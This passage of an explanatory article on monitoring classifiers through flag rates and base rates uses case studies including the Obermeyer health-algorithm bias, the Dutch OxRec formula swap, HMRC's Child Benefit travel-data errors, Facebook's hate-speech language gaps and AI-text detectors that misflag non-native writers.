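The flag rate falls to 9% in both of the last two rows, but returns rise when the classifier fails, because fewer patients get the help they need, and fall when the risk falls. The hospital must wait for the outcomes to make this comparison, which works only if the treatment helps patients and remains about as effective as before.

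Feedback can also make a model look better than it is. One of the biases Feng and colleagues list arises when hospitals are more likely to readmit emergency patients whom the algorithm has already labelled high-risk, which makes the prediction more likely to come true.

Their 2023 paper tests several ways of monitoring a readmission model under feedback. In the simulations, doctors adhered closely to the algorithm's advice about whom to follow up. After 500 patients, the researchers raised the true risk of readmission by 10% or 20%, for all patients or only for some, and measured how quickly each method raised an alarm. A naive method, which took the recorded outcomes at face value, was the fastest when the change affected everyone but could be among the slowest otherwise.

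The naive method's speed is not a reason to prefer it, because it was partly detecting the effect of treatment. The follow-up appointments worked, so the share of flagged patients who were readmitted had already dropped substantially when the algorithm went into use. Every simulation also contained a genuine deterioration, so the comparison doesn't measure how often the naive method raises false alarms. Among the methods that allowed for treatment, the most powerful one checked whether predicted risks were too extreme in any of several patient groups. Assigning follow-up partly at random removes the bias, but it sped up detection only when the change affected patients who received follow-up.

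The 2024 paper examines a simpler remedy, monitoring only untreated patients, whose outcomes the algorithm hasn't altered. But most of these patients have low predicted risk. Feng and colleagues prove that the remedy is still valid if the operator compares predictions with outcomes at each level of predicted risk, instead of using one overall error rate, and if one of two conditions is met. Either doctors must base treatment decisions only on the predicted risk and other recorded factors, or any bias from unrecorded factors must stay constant over time.

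The remedy still needs some high-risk patients to go untreated. In simulations where the model deteriorated most for high-risk patients, detection took longer the more doctors trusted the model, because they left fewer of those patients untreated. At the highest level of trust, a rival method that gave extra weight to the few high-risk patients left untreated failed to detect the deterioration, even though the researchers had given it the true treatment probabilities. In their other simulations, more trust did not always slow detection.

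They also replayed the method on real data from 2,434 patients at the University of California, San Francisco. The model, trained on operations between January 2018 and May 2019, predicted nausea and vomiting after surgery. Monitoring began in mid-December 2019, and the alarm came in late 2020. The researchers offer three possible causes: anaesthetists had changed how they gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and the virus had affected many patients' health. The settings also allowed a 20% chance of a false alarm. Even with a recorded outcome for each monitored patient, the method could signal that predictions and outcomes no longer matched but could not identify the cause.

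### A model that predicted the wrong thing

The best-documented case of a wrong target is a commercial algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. By industry estimates, organisations apply algorithms of this type to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

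The extra care consisted of dedicated nurses and additional appointments for people with complex needs. At the large academic hospital in the study, the programme automatically selected patients with scores above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who decided whether to enrol them. The algorithm calculated each score from the previous year's insurance claims, without using the patient's race.

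The researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients from 2013 to 2015, all of them insured. To measure health independently of the score, they counted each patient's active chronic conditions in medical records and used laboratory results and vital signs, including blood pressure, blood sugar and kidney function. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney disease and anaemia among Black patients than among White patients with the same score.

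The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care, as its makers had trained it to do, and was about equally accurate for Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost an average of $35,541 a year and White patients $34,059. But with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less than White patients, so accurate cost predictions understated how ill Black patients were by comparison. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the cost gap to barriers that poorer patients face even with insurance, and to differences in how doctors treat Black patients and how much those patients trust their doctors.

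Comparing flag rates would probably not have exposed the problem. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those the algorithm selected automatically. If it selected the top 3% of scores, it flagged about 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of White patients. That ratio of 1.6 matches the ratio of their average numbers of chronic conditions (1.90 for Black patients and 1.20 for White patients), so the flag rates would have looked reasonable. But the programme was for the sickest few, and two groups with moderately different averages can differ much more in their share of very sick patients. The expected rate should have come from the share of each group that was ill enough to need the programme.

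To estimate the effect of the bias, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They repeatedly replaced a healthier White patient just above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient just below it, until the Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally healthy. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That widely quoted figure comes from a simulation that used the conditions patients turned out to have, which no algorithm can know in advance. A more realistic estimate comes from a second experiment, in which the researchers trained new models on the same hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group for the model trained to predict cost and 26.7% for the model trained to predict chronic conditions. Changing the target nearly doubled the share, a large effect but much smaller than in the simulation.

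The programme might have distorted these results by improving the health of the people it enrolled, but several checks ruled out a large effect of this kind. The records may also be incomplete, because patients who see doctors less often may have undiagnosed conditions. This would probably make Black patients look healthier than they were, so the true gap may be wider.

Doctors did little to correct the bias. Of the patients who eventually enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have given 26.9%.

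After the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients nationwide and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. In 2019 they were working together to include such changes in a future version, with the researchers unpaid. The 84% reduction came from a test on stored data, so it doesn't establish how much patient selection improved in hospitals.

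## Which failures leave the totals looking normal?

The American health algorithm flagged a plausible share of Black patients but missed many of the sickest. Two government systems have since failed while their totals also looked normal. In a Dutch tool for predicting reoffending, errors in opposite directions largely offset each other. A British search for families who had moved abroad flagged an ordinary number in Northern Ireland, but nine in ten of those flags were wrong.

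### A reoffending tool with its formulas swapped

Probation services in the Netherlands advise prosecutors and judges about suspects and offenders. In 2018 they began using OxRec, a tool developed at the University of Oxford, to estimate each person's chance of reoffending within one or two years. A probation officer entered 13 characteristics, such as age, sex, employment and drug misuse, and the software returned a percentage and a category. For reoffending of any kind, a risk below 30% counted as low, 30% to 50% as medium and above 50% as high. Staff had to use the tool whenever they wrote an advisory report, and they ran it about 43,500 times a year.

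*Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("risky use of algorithms"), published by the Dutch Justice and Security Inspectorate in February 2026, reported that the software had never calculated the risk correctly. OxRec has one formula for people who have been in detention and another for people who have not, and the software swapped them. As a result, the estimates were too low for prisoners and too high for other people.

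OxRec adds or subtracts a set amount for each characteristic. Drug misuse should have added 0.571 to the score for general reoffending, but the software also got this number wrong and added 0.512, which slightly understated drug users' risk. A third fault was that the software treated people detained for less than six months as if they had never been detained. This did no further harm because the swap gave them the prisoners' formula, which was the right one.

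To measure the effect, the Inspectorate generated every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million, and calculated each risk twice, once correctly and once as the probation software did. The comparison also included the effect of migration background and severe mental illness, which the Dutch version left out.

| Category compared with the correct one | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
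|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

For general reoffending, about 21% of the categories were wrong. The Inspectorate's press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), rounds this up to "approximately a quarter".

### Why the average hardly moved

Of every 1,000 combinations, 144 received a category that was too low and 67 received one that was too high. These 211 errors partly cancel out in the totals. If no error skipped a category, the drop in high-risk labels and the rise in low-risk labels add up to only 77. If those 77 were split evenly, each total would change by about 4 percentage points. An operator whose expected rate could be off by five points would have had no reason to investigate.

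The errors in the percentages also offset each other. The estimated risk of general reoffending was too low in 75% of combinations, by 4.9 points on average, and too high in the rest, by 6.2 points on average. The typical error was about 5 points, but the average prediction was only about 2 points too low. For violent reoffending, the average prediction was off by about a quarter of a point.

These figures describe combinations of answers, and real people are not spread evenly across them. Half of the simulated cases are women, for example, but women made up only 6% of the released prisoners and 12% of the people on probation in the Dutch records used to test OxRec before its launch (Fazel, Wolf and colleagues, 2019, *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation*).

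The mix of estimates that were too high and too low may also have been different in practice. Three of OxRec's four categories for length of detention are six months or longer, so if the simulation gave all four equal weight, three-quarters of its cases had long detentions. That may be why so many of its estimates were too low. Real caseloads include many suspects and people on probation who have not been detained, and the swap raised their estimates. The average estimate in practice may therefore have been even closer to the correct average than the simulation suggests, or it may have been too high. Nobody has checked whether the 21% applies to real cases, but if it does, about 9,000 people a year received the wrong category.

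The tool's own history would not have revealed the faults, because they were there from the first day. Its agreement with probation officers would not have revealed them either. The officers' final judgement matched OxRec's category in 78% of cases, but they saw the score immediately before recording that judgement, and they had heard in a training podcast that their own opinion was no more reliable than tossing a coin. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the score was right.

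### Whether separate totals would have exposed the swap

Comparing prisoners with other people would probably have exposed the swapped formulas for general reoffending. The swap lowered prisoners' estimates, so the correct formula must give prisoners a higher risk than other people with the same characteristics. As an invented example, suppose that 45% of released prisoners and 35% of other people reoffend, that correct predictions would match those rates, and that the swap moves each group's average by six points. The average prediction would fall to 39% for prisoners and rise to 41% for other people, reversing the order of the two groups.

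| | Expected to reoffend | Average prediction after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| 500 released prisoners | 45% | 39% |
| 500 people not detained | 35% | 41% |
| **All 1,000** | **40%** | **40%** |

The overall average is exactly right, but the averages for both groups are clearly wrong and in the wrong order. In reality, the order might not have reversed, because prisoners also tend to differ in other ways that the software handled correctly. In that case, the operator would have needed numbers for each group, not just a ranking, to detect the failure.

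Those numbers were available from Fazel and colleagues, who followed 9,072 released prisoners and 6,329 people on probation for two years and recorded who reoffended. After a few months of predictions, probation services could have compared the average prediction for each group with its recorded rate, without waiting to see who reoffended this time. The records dated from 2011–2012 and would not have covered suspects awaiting trial, but gaps of six points in opposite directions for the two groups are hard to attribute to a general change in crime.

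The same comparison would have been far less useful for violent reoffending, where the average error was one percentage point or less. If 15% of a group commit a new violent offence, an operator needs records of about 10,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point error. Even then, the operator couldn't tell that error from a real one-point change in the rate since 2012.

The wrong number for drug misuse would have been almost impossible to detect from totals. OxRec uses a Cox model, in which lowering the score by 0.059 lowers the predicted rate of reoffending by about 6%. A drug user with a correct risk of 40% would have received about 38%. That error is about 2 points, and chance alone moves the observed rate among 1,000 drug users by about 1.5 points.

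### What reading the code revealed

The Inspectorate found the faults by comparing the source code and the functional design, a document that sets out what the software is supposed to do, with the published formulas. The version history showed that the faults dated from 2018. No suspicious total had prompted the investigation. The Inspectorate chose probation because the algorithms affect vulnerable people and because critics had warned that some of OxRec's inputs might discriminate.

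It told the probation services about its first findings in July 2025. They corrected the swap that autumn and stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the government sent the report to parliament. The responsible minister said in parliamentary answers that the services could not have paused its use earlier because staff first needed new working arrangements (*Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris*, Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026).

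Nobody can now establish whether the wrong scores changed any advice, because the advice always included an officer's own judgement, which cannot be reconstructed, according to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026). The probation services intend to bring OxRec back after checking the whole program, and the government expects to report on progress in autumn 2026.

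### Families labelled as emigrants

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents who move abroad usually lose their entitlement, but many don't tell HMRC they have left. In 2024 HMRC began matching claimants against airline passenger records held by the Home Office, the interior ministry, and flagging anyone who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks.

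Between August and October 2025, HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries based on these flags. It immediately suspended each family's payments and asked for proof that they lived in the UK. Marks (2026), a letter from HMRC's chief executive to a parliamentary committee, gives the results as of late July 2026. About 14,400 of the families were eligible, and about 9,300 (39%) were not. In Northern Ireland, 744 of the 826 families investigated were eligible, so 90% of the flags there were wrong.

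The main cause was the land border with the Republic of Ireland. A family could fly out of Belfast on holiday, fly back to Dublin because it was cheaper or more convenient, and drive home. Nobody checks passports at the border, so the Home Office had a record of the departure and none of the return. Other families flew between England and Dublin, and the data showed them leaving the UK for Ireland. According to *Around 90% of NI parents were wrongly targeted*, a report by the Belfast news site The Detail, some families had flown back to Belfast, but the Home Office had no record of the journey.

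Other gaps in the data affected the whole country. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the UK's public spending watchdog, explains that airlines submit passenger details before departure, so a family that cancelled its trip at the last minute could still appear to have left. Anyone who flew out and came back by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel also had no recorded return.

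### An ordinary share of the flags

Northern Ireland's 826 enquiries were 3.5% of the total. The ideal comparison is with its share of families receiving Child Benefit, which the government publishes each year in *Child Benefit Statistics* (2026). As a rough guide, Northern Ireland has a little under 3% of the UK's people, and its share of claimants is probably slightly higher because its population is younger. If its share were between 2.8% and 3.5%, an operator would expect about 670 to 830 enquiries.

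The actual number was therefore somewhere between normal and a quarter above normal. An excess of a quarter would be too large to attribute to chance, but regions also differ in how often people fly and how many emigrate, so the count alone would hardly have looked odd.

The problem becomes obvious when the flags are divided into right and wrong ones. If Northern Ireland had received 3% of each kind, the figures would have been:

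| | At 3% of the UK total | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Family not eligible (flag correct) | 280 | 82 |
| Family eligible (flag wrong) | 430 | 744 |
| **All enquiries** | **710** | **826** |

There were about 310 more wrong flags than expected and 200 fewer correct ones, so the total was only about 110 higher than expected. The land border may explain the shortage of correct flags too, since a family that moves to the Republic by road leaves no flight record. If so, the same gap in the data caused both false alarms and misses.

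The exact error rates are somewhat uncertain. HMRC let many families confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, and some of them may not have been eligible. But it also stopped paying families who never replied, and some of them may still have been living in the UK. Neither problem is likely to explain why 90% of flags were wrong in Northern Ireland and about 60% elsewhere.

*Child Benefit* (Tomlinson, 2026), a Treasury minister's written answer from January, reported 346 enquiries in Northern Ireland, or 1.5% of the total. That is about half the share its population would suggest, so an operator checking these early figures might have wrongly concluded that the exercise was overlooking the region.

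An overall error rate of 71%, reported that same month, was also too high. HMRC could confirm eligible families quickly but had to wait for replies before deciding that a family was ineligible, so most of the first cases it closed involved eligible families. The ineligible share of closed cases was 8% in December, 27% in January and 39% in July.

### Warnings from the pilot

HMRC had evidence of the problem before it expanded the exercise. In a pilot between March and December 2024, it sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants and received 4,262 matches. The Detail's *HMRC rolled out anti-fraud system despite pilot showing almost 80% error rate* reported that only 28 of the 129 flagged families in Northern Ireland had left.

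Those 129 were about 3% of the matches, so the region's share looked normal in the pilot as well. But 78% of its flags were wrong, compared with 46% across the UK on the National Audit Office's figures. With 129 families, that difference is about seven standard deviations. HMRC judged the pilot by its national result. In the enquiries it opened, 61% of claims were ineligible, which was better than its usual 50% in Child Benefit checks.

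HMRC then removed a safeguard. During the pilot, experienced staff had looked up each flagged parent in the payroll tax records and dropped the case if the parent was still working in the UK. Experienced staff were not available in time for the larger exercise, so HMRC used temporary staff. It judged the payroll check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process, after families had already lost their payments.

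The check had never been enough by itself. In the pilot it cleared 527 families, but another 1,411 eligible families still had to prove they qualified. Payroll records don't cover the self-employed or parents who are out of work.

HMRC did compare one total with its expected value, but the comparison was falsely reassuring. The pilot had searched for absences over the previous 12 months, while the Home Office data for the larger exercise went back five years. HMRC had not planned this change and at first did not notice it, because the share of claimants who matched was about the same as before. A longer period should catch more absences, so something else presumably lowered the rate, though the National Audit Office does not identify it. Because of the extra years, HMRC opened enquiries about children born after the absence in question.

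### The people who noticed

The families exposed the failure. In the week beginning 22 September, HMRC handled 403 calls from people under enquiry. A week later it handled 1,131, and by the end of October more than 3,200. Part of the increase came from the growing number of enquiries, but calls also rose from 8% to 16% of active cases. Journalists and members of parliament took up the complaints from mid-October. HMRC stopped opening new enquiries at the end of the month, brought back a simpler payroll check and restored payments to 5,327 families by mid-November.

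The total number of complaints about Child Benefit did not rise, so an operator who watched only that total would have missed the failure. Only about one in 290 of the families who receive the benefit were under enquiry, and many of them phoned or contacted their MP instead of complaining formally.

When HMRC restarted the exercise in March 2026, it added ferry and rail data and left out people from Northern Ireland whose recorded journey was to the Republic. At first it also left out people from Northern Ireland who had travelled elsewhere, but soon included them again because their rate of ineligible claims was similar to the rest of the UK's. The fault mainly affected one route, so even a separate total for Northern Ireland included both reliable and unreliable flags.

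### The right number of flags on the wrong people

A flag rate depends only on how many cases the classifier flags, so it cannot show whether those are the right cases. In the extreme case, a fault attaches every result to the wrong person and the flag rate stays the same. The National Audit Office lists misattributed travel records among the errors in HMRC's data, and a faulty join between two databases can misattribute every record at once.

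Suppose the classifier in region B works properly and flags 200 of 1,000 cases. Of those flags, 160 are correct, and the classifier misses another 40 positive cases. A fault then shuffles the results among the 1,000 people. There are still 200 flags, but only about 40 fall on positive cases. The number of wrong outputs rises from 80 to about 320, while the flag rate stays at 20%.

Separate totals for regions A and B reveal the fault only if it shuffles results between the regions. The two flag rates then become almost equal, and an operator who expects 12.5% and 20% will notice. A shuffle within each region leaves both rates exactly as expected. The operator could still compare flag rates by age or another characteristic that predicts risk, because a random shuffle would make those rates equal too.

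### Quotas that fix the flag rate

Many organisations can follow up only a certain number of cases, so they flag the highest-scoring ones until they reach their limit. The American care programme described earlier did this by automatically selecting patients above the 97th percentile. Such a system flags 3% of patients whether its scores are excellent or random, and it would still flag 3% if the number of seriously ill patients doubled. OxRec instead used fixed cut-offs of 30% and 50%, so the share of people in each category could change.

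With a quota, the operator can still compare groups, but the comparison is harder to interpret. Suppose a health service can follow up 325 people and has 1,000 cases in each of regions A and B. A working classifier flags 125 people in A and 200 in B. Then a fault lowers the scores in region B, and 100 people who should be flagged there drop below the cut-off. The next-highest scores all belong to people in region A, who take the free places. Region A now has 225 flags and region B has 100.

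The total is still 325, but the figures for both regions look wrong. Someone who saw only region A's figures would conclude that its classifier had begun to raise false alarms, although its scores had not changed. If each region has its own quota, the regional figures look normal too.

When a classifier flags a fixed quota of people, the lowest flagged score can reveal failures that don't change the flag rate. If blank inputs halve every risk score, the classifier will still flag the same number of people, but the lowest flagged score might drop from 60% to 30%. The operator can also track how many cases exceed a fixed cut-off that isn't used to make decisions.

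### Adjusting the system until the total fits

An operator can also defeat the check by adjusting the predictions to produce the expected total. Before OxRec launched, its developers found that it greatly overestimated reoffending in the Netherlands. They had built it from the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners, and the Dutch group reoffended less. Instead of retraining the tool, they multiplied every prediction by the same constant so that the average matched the observed rate.

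Multiplying every prediction by a constant is a legitimate way to correct an average, but the resulting match is not evidence that the model works, because the developers created it. The adjustment also left the order of the predictions unchanged, so it could not improve OxRec's ability to rank people by risk. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin and 1 is perfect, that ability was 0.75 in Sweden and 0.68 in the Netherlands.

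The developers made this adjustment in their own study, with the correct formulas, so it did not conceal the later software faults. An operator who adjusts a live system is at greater risk of concealing a fault. Suppose that region B's failing classifier flags 9% of cases and the operator lowers its cut-off until it flags the expected 20%. If the scores of the unflagged cases no longer carry any information, the 110 extra flags per 1,000 people fall at random among the 910 who were unflagged, 150 of whom are positive. About 18 of the new flags are correct and 92 are false alarms, so the number of wrong outputs per 1,000 rises from 190 to 264 even though the flag rate now matches the expected rate.

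An operator who has to recalibrate should therefore keep the unadjusted scores and continue to monitor them. The size of each adjustment is also informative, since having to change the constant every few months suggests that something else is changing.

### Groups that nobody recorded

Separate totals can expose a fault only in groups that the records distinguish. The original OxRec gave a higher score to people with a severe mental illness such as psychosis. The Dutch records used to test it lacked this information, so the Dutch version assumed that nobody had such an illness. Probation officers could not enter a diagnosis even when they knew of one. The tool therefore underestimated the risk for these people, and its log did not identify them, so nobody could use it to calculate their average prediction.

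If 3% of people had a severe mental illness and the estimates for them were ten points too low, the overall average would fall by only 0.3 points. Recalibrating the average would remove even that difference, by making everyone else's estimates slightly too high.

Sometimes the data needed to compare groups exist but cannot be used. HMRC sent a 14-page form with more than 70 questions to families who had travelled to European Economic Area countries, and a much shorter one to everyone else. It believed that most of the families under enquiry had received the long form, but it could not tell the National Audit Office how many, because the data were too hard to extract. So it could not have compared the two groups while the exercise was running.

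People who know the population can often name the missing group in advance. Advice NI, a charity that HMRC funds to help people with tax and benefits, told The Detail that it could have warned of the effect on Northern Ireland if HMRC had told it about the new checks.

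## Does the check work for classifiers that read text?

Companies use classifiers to find hate speech in posts, AI-written passages in essays and signs of crisis in chat messages. A flag-rate check can reveal that such a classifier doesn't work in a particular language, or that it mistakes one style of writing for another. But the content these classifiers are meant to detect is often so rare that false alarms outnumber correct flags, and few outside sources indicate how common it should be.

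### A dangerous country that looks quiet

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave internal company documents to the US Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission. A study of Afghanistan among them called the "action rate" for hate speech there "worryingly low at 0.23 per cent". Kissane quotes this line in *Meta in Myanmar, Part III* and takes it to mean the share of hate speech that Facebook removed. MultiLingual's *Facebook linguistic gaps allow hate speech to spread, don’t match demographic realities* cites a compatible figure of less than 1% from Politico. The line doesn't specify what the 0.23% is a share of, but Kissane's reading is plausible because other documents in the same disclosure estimate that Facebook acted on only 2% to 5% of hate speech overall.

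A platform that misses nearly everything in one country will make that country look peaceful. Suppose that 0.1% of posts are hateful in a calm country and 1% in a dangerous one, and that the platform removes 5% of hateful posts in the first and 0.23% in the second:

| Per million posts | Calm country | Dangerous country |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Removed | 50 | 23 |
| Left online | 950 | 9,977 |

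Someone who saw only the removals would think the dangerous country had less than half as much hate speech as the calm one, when it has ten times as much.

In Afghanistan, the main gap was language. The Reuters article *Facebook knew about, failed to police, abusive content globally* (Culliford and Heath, 2021) reported that Facebook had no hate-speech classifier for Pashto, one of the country's two main languages. The company also had no list of Afghan slurs from which to build a filter, according to MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021). Users could do little to make up for this. Facebook had not published its rules in Pashto or Dari, the other main language, and CNN's *Internal Facebook documents revealed* describes a January 2021 research note that found only a few of the categories for reporting hate speech existed in Pashto.

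So automatic flags and user reports were probably both low for the same reason. An operator who used one to set an expected rate for the other might have found nothing odd.

Facebook had a better source for an expected rate. Every six months it reviewed a list of countries at risk of violence. Former staff told Culliford and Heath that it chose the countries based on unrest, ethnic violence, existing laws and number of users, none of which depends on what a classifier flags. A country on the list with hardly any flags per million posts would have been an obvious place to look for a missing classifier, even though the list didn't rank countries by hate speech. Facebook told the reporters that it used AI to detect hate speech in more than 50 languages and that its reviewers covered more than 70. It declined to say how many countries had no working hate-speech classifier.

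The company's public figures concealed the problem. Facebook reported that, of the hate speech it removed, its systems found about 95% before any user complained. As Kissane points out, that is a share of the removed posts, not of all hateful posts. If Facebook removes 100 of 2,000 hateful posts and its software finds 95 of those 100, the software catches 4.75% of the hateful posts. If a broken reporting tool let users report only one of the other five, the published figure would rise from 95% to 99%.

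### What platforms now report by language

The Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, requires more informative figures. According to *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), very large platforms must publish indicators of their automated systems' accuracy for each official EU language, and the reporting rules specify accuracy, precision and recall (sensitivity). These are the figures an operator would need for a flag-rate check, although the official languages don't include Arabic, Pashto or Burmese.

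*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first reports in the EU's standard format, which cover eight platforms in the second half of 2025. Only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official EU languages. X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube broke their figures down by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. The paper contradicts itself about LinkedIn, listing it once as reporting by language and once as reporting by country.

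The overall figures have a more basic problem, which a little arithmetic exposes. Misses are the base rate times one minus recall. For every correct flag there are (1 − precision) ÷ precision false alarms. Adding the two gives

**share of wrong outputs = base rate × [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision]**

The share of wrong outputs is one minus accuracy, so a platform's three published figures determine the base rate in the cases it tested:

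| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% (rounded) | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1.1% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | none possible |

TikTok's figures imply a base rate of 96%, which is implausible as the share of all its videos that break the rules. TikTok and X probably measured their systems on posts that had already been singled out as suspicious. If so, their high recall doesn't account for violations that nobody noticed, and an operator can't use it to predict how many ordinary posts the system should flag. Snapchat's figures can't all describe one set of yes/no decisions, because a classifier with its precision and recall would be wrong in at most about 11% of cases, and Snapchat's error rate is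 16%. The company may have averaged several systems or tested them on different data. Other platforms may have done the same, so the implied base rates can only be used to check whether the figures are consistent with each other.

YouTube's figures are consistent with each other, and they show that accuracy is a poor measure of how well a system detects a rare class. A system that catches 0.15% of violations is still right 98.9% of the time, and so is one that flags nothing. YouTube may have defined recall in an unusual way, since it reported a recall of 99.96% for advertisements.

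Independent researchers can supply the missing base rate, but it takes a lot of work. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues had native speakers read 540,000 tweets in eight languages, sampled from all public tweets posted on one day in September 2022. On average, 0.29% were hateful. Five months later, 20% of the hateful tweets were gone, but users had probably deleted some of them, and account suspensions explained only 8.6%.

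Hateful tweets were only about 2.6 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral ones, and even that difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 5.6). If removal is treated as the flag, this difference is the slope in the flag-rate formula, sensitivity + specificity − 1. With a slope of 0.026, doubling hate speech from 0.29% to 0.58% of tweets would raise the share removed by less than 0.01 percentage points. Twitter's removal totals therefore contained almost no information about how much hate speech there was.

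Tonneau and colleagues also tested publicly available classifiers and found them especially weak in non-European languages. They did not detect a difference between languages in what Twitter removed, but hateful tweets were so rare that they could have detected only a large difference. In a simulation with the number of moderators Twitter reported, users saw meaningfully less hate speech in German, French and English, while Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese remained effectively unmoderated.

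An operator with a smaller budget can sample more heavily from the tweets that classifiers score highest. At a base rate of 0.29%, a random sample of 10,000 tweets contains about 29 hateful ones, and chance alone could make that anything from 18 to 40. But about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% that the classifiers scored highest, so a sample of 10,000 from that group would contain about 450. The operator would still need to sample the remaining tweets, which include the other half, and weight each sample by the share of tweets it represents.

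Staffing levels can also suggest which languages to check. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compares the number of moderators per language with the volume of posts, using data published under the EU law. The Media Leader reports that, relative to post volume, X had 7% as many moderators for Arabic and Spanish as for English, and 9% as many for Portuguese. When a language has few moderators, a low count of violations in it is weak evidence of good behaviour.

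Evidence from Myanmar is more encouraging but limited. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) followed 232 hateful Facebook posts, and more than half disappeared before the monitors reported them, far above the removal rates in the 2021 documents. But the monitors could follow only posts they had found, and those may also be easier for Facebook to find.

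### Essays that no machine could have written

Detectors of AI-written text are easier to check for false alarms, because millions of essays date from before AI could write them, and any of these that a detector flags is a false alarm.

In the best-known check of this kind, Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers (*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, 2023). On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-generated. The same detectors were almost perfect on essays by American eighth-graders, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which includes the study. A school that had tested the detectors only on American pupils would have concluded that they worked, so an operator needs a known-zero group for each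 kind of writer.

The false alarms occurred because many detectors measure perplexity, which is how hard it is for a language model to predict the next word. AI text tends to be predictable, and so does the writing of people with a small vocabulary. The researchers tested this by having ChatGPT rewrite the essays. The detectors flagged fewer TOEFL essays after ChatGPT gave them richer words, and more American essays after it simplified their words.

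Those detectors are now out of date, and two current commercial ones, GPTZero and Pangram, do much better. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran both on admissions essays submitted before the release of ChatGPT. Both rarely labelled an essay as AI-written, but also counting their labels for mixed human and AI writing as AI use raised the false-alarm rate considerably. For GPTZero, counting those labels and accepting less confident verdicts together raised the rate about tenfold. A university therefore needs to know which labels and confidence setting a detector's error rate applies to.

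The false positive rate is also higher per applicant than per essay. If a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of essays and each applicant submits five, about 2.5% of honest applicants will have at least one essay flagged, or about 250 out of 10,000.

The old weakness may persist in free tools. *Style as a Confound* (2026) tested 13 public detectors on academic writing by non-native speakers, and ten of them rely on a language model's word probabilities, the kind of measure behind the detectors' errors in 2023. Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, has reported that its own tool is significantly harsher on non-native writers only for texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). That paper also mentions anecdotal evidence that detectors mistake autistic people's writing for AI text. A university that records students' first languages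 can compare flag rates by language, but it will rarely know which students are autistic.

A known-zero group also makes the live flag rate easier to interpret. If a detector flags 0.5% of old essays and 20% of this year's, false alarms at the old rate can't explain the increase. But if it flags 61.3% of a group's human essays, even a live rate of 65% would be weak evidence of AI use. If the detector catches 90% of AI essays, the estimate would be that about 13% of the group used AI, but it would fall to zero if the true false-alarm rate were 65%.

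However, old essays become a worse guide over time. Students who read a lot of AI text may start to write like it, and a detector's makers may have trained it on old essays, which would make its error rate look too low.

### When one case in a thousand is positive

Text classifiers often look for something very rare, such as hateful posts or messages from someone in crisis. Suppose the base rate is 0.1%, sensitivity is 90% and specificity is 99%. Of a million cases, 1,000 are positive, and the classifier flags 900 of them. It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 negatives. The flag rate is 1.09%, about eleven times the base rate, and 92% of the flags are wrong.

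If sensitivity falls to 50%, the flag rate falls only to 1.05%, but it almost doubles if specificity falls by one point, to 98%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) derives the general rule that the relative error in the measured rate of content that breaks a platform's policies depends on the false-alarm rate divided by the base rate.

Specificity in this example would have to be about 99.91% for half of the flags to be right. Confirming a specificity that high takes a lot of labelling. An operator needs roughly 380,000 negative cases with verified labels to measure a false-alarm rate of 0.1% to within 0.01 percentage points.

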